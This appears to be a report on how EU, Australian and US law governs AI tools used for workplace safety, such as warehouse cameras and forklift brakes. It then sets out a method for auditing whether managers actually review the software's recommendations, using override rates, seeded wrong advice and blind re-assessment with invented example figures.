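Many systems will not have to comply on the new dates. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers employers as well as vendors. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

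The exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a fitness tool in November 2027, a warehouse could buy the same tool in 2029 and have none of the duties in the table, as long as the design hasn't changed.

The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving the design. But cloud software changes so often that many systems may lose the exemption anyway. The amendment doesn't specify how large a change must be. If version 4.2 of the warehouse's software gives lower scores than version 4.1, it isn't obvious whether that counts as a significant change in design. Employers should at least record the date of first sale and keep a list of later versions.

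### How machinery left the direct regime

A forklift brake that uses AI to detect people is a clear example of a safety component. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines listed collision detection in machinery as an example. Two months later, lawmakers removed machinery from the Act's direct regime.

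The European Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, but almost none apply directly to products under Section B laws, so lawmakers write comparable requirements into those laws instead. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

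The delegated acts must reflect the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight, as well as its articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 26 is not on the list. This makes some sense, because the Machinery Regulation is addressed mainly to manufacturers, but it means the delegated acts need not require an employer to assign a competent overseer to the brake, keep its logs or tell drivers about it.

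The argument for the change is that the two laws might overlap. A forklift manufacturer could have had to assess the same brake under both, and authorities might have interpreted the laws differently. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the change as part of a set of measures to simplify the EU's digital rules and make them more consistent.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) illustrates the ETUC's case with an imagined forklift whose AI emergency brake doesn't react when someone hidden by stacked boxes walks into the forklift's path. The driver stops just in time, but afterwards there is no record from which the driver or a safety representative can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.

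Ståhl and Romani answer the duplication argument by arguing that the Act already had ways to prevent double work. This is a strong point, because the amendment's own recitals list three provisions that let manufacturers fit AI risks into their existing procedures. Lifts, toys and medical devices have the same overlap but remain under the direct regime, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes. The Commission can switch off individual requirements that duplicate product law for these products, and it could have done the same for forklifts. Ståhl and Romani attribute the special treatment of machinery to lobbying by parts of the industry.

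Their complaint about a gap until 2028 is weaker. The Act's rules for lifts and medical devices start on the same day as the deadline for machinery, so forklift drivers will wait no longer than other workers if the Commission meets that deadline. They could still lose some of the Act's protections, because nobody yet knows how the Commission will carry over each requirement. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. As Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

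They also overstate the point when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, it requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a brake whose software stopped learning before the brake was sold. The records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms, so the driver in the example would still have no right to see them.

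### Telling workers and consulting them

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers about high-risk systems. The older Framework Directive also requires employers to consult workers about any new technology that affects safety and health, whether or not the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. Employers must consult in good time, before they decide. While the firm can still choose another product, the warehouse's safety representative could ask how many dangerous crossings the strict setting misses.

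After consulting workers, the employer may go ahead even if they object. National law can give workers more power. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), permits laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. In Germany, a works council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

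Some evidence suggests that employers can consult workers and still benefit from the technology. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms in a country with strong works councils are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the result counts against the claim that consultation only causes delay.

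### Platform work and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules where people get their work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), published two days before the deadline, called on governments to adopt the necessary laws urgently.

The directive covers "algorithmic management", where software assigns work or makes decisions about workers. It gives workers the right to information about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also have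 enough competent staff to oversee the system, give them authority to override it and protect them from punishment for doing so.

The directive gives platforms additional safety duties toward workers who count as employees. A platform must assess whether its automated systems create risks of accidents, stress or physical strain, and introduce preventive measures. It may not use the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. An app that sets delivery times so short that couriers run red lights would probably break this rule, even if no courier has yet had an accident. Self-employed workers have the rights to explanation and review, but platforms do not owe them these safety duties.

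A courier suspended by an app can demand written reasons and a review, but ordinary employees have no equivalent set of rights. A forklift driver taken off driving by a tool that assesses fitness for work, for example, must rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, once it applies, Article 86 of the AI Act.

The planned Quality Jobs Act could narrow this difference. On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission can adopt only a proposal, which Parliament and the Council can change or reject, so any new duties are probably years away.

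Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the act to outlaw intrusive surveillance and give workers access to an independent human reviewer. It should also require employers to assess the risks of these systems and take responsibility for software they buy from vendors. They also want collective bargaining over how the systems are designed, because workers have little influence if they first hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

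### Inspection rights in New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia, has added digital systems to its general safety law instead of writing a separate AI law. *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a page by the regulator SafeWork NSW, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The law has no high-risk class, so it covers a simple rota program as well as a neural network.

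The Act makes two changes to employers' duties. It spells out that their general duty includes ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the use of digital work systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. It also adds a specific duty for systems that allocate work. The wording in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) requires employers to consider whether the allocation leads to any of four risks:

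- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable performance metrics
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

According to the law journal LSJ, employers must assess digital allocation of work as a system of work, like any other way of organising a job.

If the invented warehouse were in Sydney, the general duty would apply to its cameras, but the specific duty would not, because the cameras do not allocate work. It is less clear whether a camera that misses a danger puts anyone "at risk from" its use, since the forklift was dangerous before the employer installed the camera. The argument that it does would be much stronger if the employer had stopped its walking inspections because of the cameras.

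The third change concerns entry permit holders, the union officials who hold permits to enter workplaces over suspected breaches of safety law. They could already inspect digital systems, according to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. The change lets them require the employer to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a system relevant to the suspected breach. Without that help, an official who is locked out cannot find the alert threshold, despite having the right to inspect the system.

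Officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice of an inspection, during business hours, according to the law firm Ashurst. Parliament added the 48-hour minimum late, along with the requirement to follow the regulator's guidelines, according to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*. Two days give the employer time to find someone who understands the system, but also time to change a setting, which a log of settings changes would show. If the officials and the employer disagree about an inspection, they can call in a SafeWork inspector or go to the Industrial Relations Commission, according to Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*.

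Most of the Act had not taken effect by mid-2026. It received assent on 18 February, but only the provisions on preparing the guidelines came into force. SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation. The new duties and the inspection power can start only on a date the government sets, at least a month after the regulator publishes the guidelines.

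How much the official can learn depends on what those guidelines count as "reasonable assistance". If it means a login and a printed manual, the official will learn little about how the software scores a crossing. If it includes a person who can replay past scores, the official could learn more than Article 86 of the AI Act would reveal, since that article gives an explanation only to the person affected and only after a decision. An official needs only to suspect a breach to use the New South Wales power, and so could use it before anyone gets hurt.

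### Evidence after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps injured people get evidence from a product's makers. Member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a packer injured at a crossing could claim against the vendor if a defect in the software contributed to the injury.

The packer would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, and most of the evidence about the defect is on the vendor's computers. The directive deals with this in steps:

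1. The packer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the injury and a list of earlier near misses that triggered no alert.
2. The court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and error rates. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
3. If the vendor doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The vendor can try to rebut this.

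Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the packer shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

All this applies to the manufacturer. It can show how often the strict setting misses a dangerous crossing, but not why the general manager refused to move the packing tables. An employer who only uses the software isn't liable under the directive, and national procedural law determines whether a court can make the employer hand over its decision records. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order users of high-risk AI, as well as providers, to disclose evidence.

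The warehouse installed version 4.2 on 2 November 2026, before the new directive's start date, so the old rules apply to it. A later update could bring the software under the new directive if it substantially modifies the product, which is another reason to record the date of every version.

### The United States

The United States relies mainly on general safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It applies whether or not they use AI, but does not require them to log what software advised. Most larger employers must record work injuries and keep those records for five years, so an investigator may find records of repeated injuries at one location but no record of the software's warnings about it.

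Under labour law, unions can request information they need for bargaining, which may include details of monitoring systems. Several states, including California and New York, require large warehouse employers to disclose work quotas and let workers request data on their own speed. These quota laws, like the dispute over Amazon's warehouses, concern the pace of work and would not require employers to disclose an alert threshold.

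### Tools that no specific rule reaches

In the EU, the AI-specific duties to keep logs and assign oversight largely do not apply to the tools most typical of preventive work. These tools include cameras that score places, predictive scores that rank sites or tasks, language models that draft risk assessments, and most wearables that only warn the wearer. General safety and data protection law still applies to all of them.

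The AI Act's duty on "AI literacy" also covers these tools. Employers must take measures to support their staff's skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in the July amendment, under which employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course for the safety manager might be enough, even if the manager still can't interpret a score of 83.

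From December 2027, a program that ranks drivers by punctuality will need logs and trained overseers, but one that decides which crossings a safety manager hears about will not. There is a reasonable case for excluding safety tools, since heavy paperwork could discourage a small firm from buying a camera that would prevent an injury, and a tool that scores crossings doesn't threaten anyone's job. But the exclusion reflects more concern about what a tool might do to the workers it watches than about what happens when it misses something.

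The barrier at the loading-dock door should appear somewhere in the employer's risk assessment, but no specific EU rule requires the firm to keep the software's weekly list, the alert threshold or the manager's reasons. The firm could end up with no record of the five proposals the manager did not act on.

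## How to audit who decided what

An audit can find gaps in traceability before anyone gets hurt. The auditor samples decisions and checks whether each one is traceable. The auditor also has to test whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes, because the records can be complete even if reviewers approved its advice carelessly.

An accident investigation asks similar questions but starts from an injury and works backwards. *The problem with root cause analysis* describes the usual method as a range of tools for establishing how and why an incident occurred. The investigator studies one chain of events in depth and already knows the outcome, which can make earlier choices look more careless than they were. An auditor studies many decisions, most of which hurt nobody, and so can estimate how often something goes wrong. People may also speak more freely to an auditor because nobody is yet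 looking for someone to blame.

### From the list of systems to the shop floor

The audit starts with a list of every AI system that influences preventive decisions. For each system, the auditor notes who receives its output, who chose its settings and what happens if nobody responds. The purchasing department's licence list won't include the chatbot on a supervisor's phone, so the auditor also has to ask supervisors what they use. It also helps to ask what each system replaced, which at the warehouse might be a weekly walk past the storage racks.

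Next, suppose the auditor samples 40 of the software's past proposals, chosen at random from all of them, including those that lapsed. (The warehouse's figures are again invented.) The auditor also picks 20 items from records of action taken: purchase orders for safety equipment, training bookings and changes to the traffic rules. These are included because a decision that someone made by phone leaves no trace in the software.

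The auditor then tries to reconstruct each decision from its record alone, before talking to anyone. For the barrier at the loading-dock door, the auditor traces the records from the fitters' invoice back to the crossings, noting every link that is missing or contradicts another. A colleague should independently reconstruct a few of the same decisions, because a record that seems clear to one person may support a different account.

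The auditor then interviews the manager, who explains the barrier from memory before opening the software and showing what was on the screen. "What would have made you reject this?" is a better question than "Did you review it?", because anyone can answer yes to the second. The auditor should also talk to supervisors and drivers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection procedure by the number of objections, since people may not know about it or may fear the consequences of using it. If no driver has ever disputed a score, the auditor should find out whether the drivers know they can.

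On the shop floor, the auditor checks that the barrier is in its recorded location and watches whether people climb over it to save time. Drivers recorded as having completed retraining should be able to describe what it covered.

The last step is to look for hazards that the system never raised. The auditor can walk the site with the workers' safety representative, without the software's list. First-aid entries and repair invoices also help. For example, an invoice for straightening a rack upright is evidence of a collision that the cameras may not have scored. *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), guidance from the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research institute, also recommends reviewing incident reports to see whether an AI system contributed by failing, giving harmful output or operating beyond its limits.

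Watching random footage is a slow way to find missed dangers. On the strict alert setting, the software misses 6 dangerous crossings a day among 9,966 that trigger no alert. An auditor would have to watch an average of 9,966 ÷ 6 = 1,661 crossings to find one, which would take over four and a half hours at ten seconds each. The auditor can find missed dangers faster by concentrating on crossings that scored just below the threshold, dimly lit places and locations where workers have reported near misses. The auditor should still include some low-scoring crossings, because a dirty lens can give every crossing a low score.

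### What the standards ask for

ISO 45001, the leading international standard for managing safety at work, already requires internal audits. According to ASSP's *Three Keys to Auditing Your Safety and Health Management System* (2020), the firm must plan how often to audit and which criteria to use, choose impartial auditors, correct the problems they find, and report relevant results to managers, workers and workers' representatives.

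A revised version of ISO 45001 reached the draft stage in June 2026, and the certification company DNV expects publication in the second half of 2027. According to DNV's *Revision ISO 45001*, the draft adds new and changing technologies to the factors that firms must consider when they look for hazards. It also explicitly requires firms to keep the results of their risk assessments as well as the methods and criteria. An auditor could start from these records, but the result of an assessment may not show who chose it over the alternatives.

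ISO/IEC 42001 is the corresponding standard for managing AI. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, it covers impact assessment, monitoring, internal audit, management review and corrective action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* sets out that clauses 4 to 10 contain the auditable requirements and Annex A contains controls for the firm to apply. One of those controls concerns event logs.

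Both standards mainly specify how a firm should organise its work, and neither sets a minimum share of wrong advice that reviewers must catch. The British Safety Council's *Why quality data is essential when using AI*, by a former principal inspector at Britain's safety regulator, says that ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation helps ensure that a firm uses an AI model in the same way every day, but doesn't ensure that the model's data are any good. The warehouse could therefore be accredited and still use a badly chosen alert threshold every day.

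The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) set out five options for managing AI risks in a 2024 commentary, summarised by its parent agency, CDC. Employers can learn to verify systems themselves, evaluate them jointly with the developer, commission an independent audit, rely on certification, or build up evidence that the system is safe in their own workplace. NIOSH suggests using existing risk assessment standards until there are suitable standards for auditing AI. It also warns that a design fault may stay hidden until the system is in use, and may then be hard to trace to its source in the algorithm.

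The Institute for Work & Health covers seven stages in the life of an AI system, from defining its purpose to retiring it. It recommends that safety professionals stress-test the system with high-risk requests before it goes into use. Afterwards, they, the firm's leaders or an AI oversight committee should watch for declining performance. When the firm retires the system, it should document how the system worked. This last step is easy to forget, and without that record an investigator may find years of scores that nobody can interpret.

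Neither institute provides a procedure for reconstructing an individual decision. CDC acknowledges in its summary that very little detailed guidance exists on evaluating these risks at work, and the Institute for Work & Health describes its framework as preliminary.

### Who should audit

The site safety manager shouldn't audit their own decisions, and the vendor shouldn't audit its own software. A safety manager from another company site would know forklifts and could work with someone who can read the logs. Both still answer to the company, so an outsider should sometimes repeat part of the audit. The workers' safety representative can help choose the sample and should see the results. Only another physician should review the medical files behind fitness decisions.

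Outside auditors need to understand AI as well as safety. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, on the grounds that their auditors need specialised knowledge. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that an auditor will recognise a workplace hazard such as a dangerous forklift lane.

### What the usual measures hide

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that the auditor can fully reconstruct. Suppose the auditor can reconstruct 34 of the 40 decisions from the software's list (85%) but only 5 of the 20 from purchase orders and bookings (25%). The firm keeps good records only of decisions that pass through the software. An audit that sampled only the software's list would have reported 85% and missed this problem. The share also doesn't measure whether the recorded reasons are true, and if a firm sets a target for it,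 staff may enter the same reason for many decisions.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people depart from, is easier to calculate and to misread. Suppose that by spring 2027 the company uses the software at five sites. Between April and June, their safety managers receive 400 recommendations, about six per site per week, and accept 380 of them, or 95%. The override rate is 20 ÷ 400 = 5%. In the week of the barrier, the manager had accepted only one line of seven, so the auditor should certainly ask what changed. But the 95% fits at least three very different situations:

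| | Good advice, careful review | Good advice, no real review | Poor advice, no real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Sound ones rejected | 0 | 19 | 17 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 0 | 19 | 57 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The managers in the last two columns reject one recommendation in twenty, regardless of its content. An auditor cannot use the acceptance rate to distinguish them from the managers in the first column, who catch every mistake.

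*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that a higher override rate isn't necessarily better and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest auditing a sample of the cases where the person agreed with the AI, since rubber-stamping would show up there. They also cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. The override rate in the first few months after a firm installs software may therefore be a poor guide to later years.

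Time spent per decision can also mislead. A manager who accepts a proposal in ten seconds may have spent an hour inspecting the crossing the day before, and a long time in the log may only mean that someone left the screen open over lunch. Very short times are still informative. If someone accepts seven proposals with long explanations in eight seconds, and there is no sign of earlier work on them, they can't have read the proposals.

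The auditor should also check whether the firm is drifting from engineering measures towards retraining and protective equipment. Suppose the auditor sorts the 400 recommendations by their level in the hierarchy of controls and follows them until the end of September:

| Stage | Elimination, substitution or engineering | Rules, training or protective equipment | Share in the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
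| Proposed | 100 | 300 | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% |
| Accepted | 84 | 296 | 84 ÷ 380 = 22% |
| Carried out | 42 | 281 | 42 ÷ 323 = 13% |

The managers accepted 95% of the measures overall, but they rejected 16% of those in the top three levels and only about 1% of the others. Measures in the top three levels accounted for 16 of the 20 rejections. The biggest loss came later, when half of the accepted measures in those levels weren't built.

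Some of this drift may be harmless. Installing a barrier takes longer than holding a training session, so the auditor should look again after another few months. The firm's earlier record also matters. If it used to carry out 15 engineering measures a quarter and now carries out 42, people may be safer even though retraining makes up a larger share of the total. Someone also has to check how measures are labelled, because a strip of tape on the floor can be recorded as a barrier.

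### Forty wrong recommendations

Auditors can use a seeded test to find out whether managers notice bad advice. They give reviewers recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. The measures above cannot establish this.

Airports have long used this method, which is called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and later notifies the security officer that it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives officers feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

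The auditor has to write the wrong recommendations for the warehouse. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) concerns AI in science, but it offers a useful procedure, which is to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified version and introduce one known fault. The auditor might take a sound proposal for a barrier and move the barrier two metres so that it blocks a fire exit. Other wrong recommendations could propose a mirror where a closed door is feasible, or an end to inspections that the cameras can't replace.

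The reviewer must also have a fair chance of spotting the fault. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that check restaurant recommendations, the evidence against each planted error was always visible, so a failure couldn't be blamed on missing information. In the warehouse, some evidence is on the screen and some can be seen only on the floor. The test can include both kinds if the auditor reports them separately.

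Between July and September, the auditor adds 40 wrong recommendations to the lists, eight per site. The managers reject 14 of them, so the catch rate is 14 ÷ 40 = 35%. With only 40 tests, chance could have moved this figure a good deal. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the catch rate (0.35), n is the number of tests (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

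1. p + z²/2n = 0.350 + 0.048 = 0.398
2. z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.96 × √(0.0057 + 0.0006) = 0.155
3. 1 + z²/n = 1.096
4. Lower end: (0.398 − 0.155) ÷ 1.096 = 0.22
5. Upper end: (0.398 + 0.155) ÷ 1.096 = 0.50

So the managers' true catch rate for errors like these plausibly lies between about 22% and 50%, and even at the upper end they miss half. The uncertainty is probably larger than this range suggests, because the formula treats the 40 results as independent, but only five people produced them, and one unusually careful manager could account for many of the catches.

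The company shouldn't use the result to rank its managers. If one manager caught three of eight seeds, the same formula would give an interval from 14% to 69%. Narrowing the company-wide interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 350 seeds, nearly as many as the genuine recommendations in a quarter.

Knowing which kinds of faults the managers caught is more useful than knowing the total. Suppose 20 of the faults were visible on the screen, and the managers caught 11. The other 20 were visible only to someone who visited the site, and the managers caught 3. The firm now has good reason to think that its managers don't visit the sites of most proposals, and should find out whether they have time to.

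A manager who rejected every recommendation would have a 100% catch rate, so the audit also needs a second figure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from a more demanding goal they call synergy, where people reject bad output, trust good output and, together with the AI, do better than either would alone. The auditor can test for this by adding some verified good recommendations and counting how many the managers reject.

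### How a test changes what it measures

People search more carefully when they expect to find something. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the normal trials, only one screen in ten contained a T. The researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, either scattered among the normal ones or as a block in the middle. In both versions, students found more of the Ts in the normal trials, with no significant rise in false alarms.

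In the warehouse, 40 seeded wrong recommendations among 400 genuine ones would make up 9% of what the managers see. If they normally see fewer errors than that, the test probably makes them more careful, and their usual catch rate may be below 35%. The extra care would skew the measurement but improve safety, and a firm could reasonably keep seeding a few wrong recommendations all year for the safety benefit alone.

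The benefit may be narrow. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the improvement depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. Finding a letter on a screen is very different from judging a barrier, but the result suggests that managers repeatedly tested on blocked fire exits will get better at noticing them and may still overlook a bad mirror. The auditor should therefore vary the test faults and base them on mistakes the software has made.

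### Keeping wrong advice off the shop floor

A seeded recommendation could injure someone if the firm carried it out. The test needs safeguards before it starts:

- The seeds are additional lines, so every genuine recommendation still reaches the manager.
- The ordering system blocks any order based on a seed. One named person at each site has the full list of seeds and can reach the fitters and supervisors at any hour.
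- The screen reveals the test as soon as the manager accepts or rejects the line, before the manager can act on it by phone.
- The auditor never seeds live alerts or advice about a real worker's fitness. A supervisor who has seen fake alerts may dismiss a real one.
- Someone else reviews every genuine recommendation that a manager rejected during the test, in case the manager mistook it for a seed.
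- The log marks the seeds permanently, so that they don't end up in the firm's statistics or the vendor's training data.

Revealing each seed immediately makes the managers more alert for the rest of the quarter, which distorts the result further. That distortion is worth accepting, because even a day's delay gives a manager time to have somebody move a barrier.

The employer should tell managers and worker representatives that tests will take place during the year, without giving dates, and agree not to discipline anyone over the results. Otherwise managers will learn to reject anything unfamiliar.

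Testing for errors of omission is harder, because withholding a genuine recommendation to see whether the manager notices the hazard would leave people exposed to it. The auditor can instead fix the hazard first, then use the old footage in an exercise, leaving the relevant recommendation off the list. The managers will know that it is an exercise, so they will probably do better than in their normal work.

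### Asking people who have not seen the advice

In a blind re-assessment, competent people assess the same situation without seeing the software's advice or the manager's decision. This tests real cases, so nobody has to plant invented mistakes.

Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the 400 recommendations at random, and the managers had accepted 57 of those 60. Two assessors, both experienced safety managers from another company, get the footage, the accident records and access to the sites, and each writes down the measure they would take. The first assessor chooses the software's measure in 42 of the 60 cases, so the managers accepted at least 57 − 42 = 15 measures that this assessor would not have chosen.

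Not all 15 are necessarily wrong, because experts also disagree with each other. If the two assessors chose different measures in 12 of the 60 cases, ordinary disagreement could explain much of the gap. To find out which measures are worse, the auditor can show both assessors the software's measure and the alternative side by side, without labels, and ask which would protect people better. If they prefer the alternative each time the software proposed retraining, the auditor has found a pattern that could not be seen from the acceptance rate.

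The assessors can also judge the 20 rejected recommendations. Suppose they agree that 12 of them were wrong. If the managers catch 35% of all wrong recommendations, as in the seeded test, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 34 in the quarter, of which the managers accepted 34 − 12 = 22. Using the ends of the interval, 50% and 22%, the estimated number accepted ranges from 12 to about 42. This estimate depends on the seeds being as hard to spot as the software's own mistakes, which nobody can be sure of, but it gives the firm a rough idea of how many bad measures to look for among the 380 it accepted.

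Blind re-assessment works best soon after the decision, because once the barrier is in place, an assessor who visits the dock door can see what the manager chose. A physician can re-assess fitness decisions from the medical files with the software's flags removed. If an assessor notices an immediate danger, the audit has to stop being blind and the employer has to act.

### No published audits to compare with

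No employer, auditor or safety inspectorate appears to have published an audit of an AI system for preventive advice that reports who decided what. The closest published cases are about data protection, such as the Italian authority's case against Foodinho. They concern decisions about individual workers rather than about barriers and crossings.

As a result, nobody can say whether a catch rate of 35% would be unusual for a warehouse. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also missed most of the wrong suggestions, but they were doing a different task in a laboratory. A firm that repeats the same test each year can at least compare its own results from year to year.

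### Where audits fail

Many audits check only paperwork. The magazine editor Bateman summarises research by Ben Hutchinson which found that safety audits weren't effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and served more as a source of comfort. An audit of human oversight could easily fail in the same way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether overseers detect bad output. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. The night supervisor who is allowed to switch off the cameras but not to close a crossing would pass both checks.

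Another weakness is that people can write their reasons afterwards. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, a firm can justify any form of oversight as the best possible option. Single decisions have the same problem, since a manager who hears that an audit is coming can fill in a year of missing reasons over a weekend. Outside time stamps will expose this. An auditor can also check whether a reason refers to something nobody knew at the time.

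Vendors may refuse to disclose how their software works. According to NIOSH's commentary, an audit should establish which components are open to inspection and which the vendor protects as trade secrets. The auditor can still test the system from outside, for example by closing an aisle and driving a forklift past a dummy with and without a high-visibility vest. Sadowski and Howard, in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, point out that safety professionals can use their familiar methods to measure how a system changes workers' exposure to hazards, even if they don't know its characteristics. They also separate the controls that an employer can apply from those that only a software developer can. If the cameras fail to recognise the dummy without its vest, only the vendor can correct the software, but the employer can keep visitors out of the aisle the same day.

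The main obstacle for small firms is the time and expertise an audit takes. Rebuilding 60 decisions at 45 minutes each takes 45 hours, not counting interviews or tests. Langer and colleagues note that testing oversight properly also takes expertise in running studies with people, and that the tests may need repeating after software updates or staff changes. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear.

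A firm with twelve employees can't produce reliable percentages. If it checked ten decisions and could reconstruct all of them, the lower bound of the Wilson interval would still be 72%. It can use the audit to find faults instead. Once a year, the owner and a worker could spend an afternoon tracing three decisions from the shop floor back to the advice, including one measure that somebody refused. If they can't work out who refused it, that one case is enough to show what to fix.
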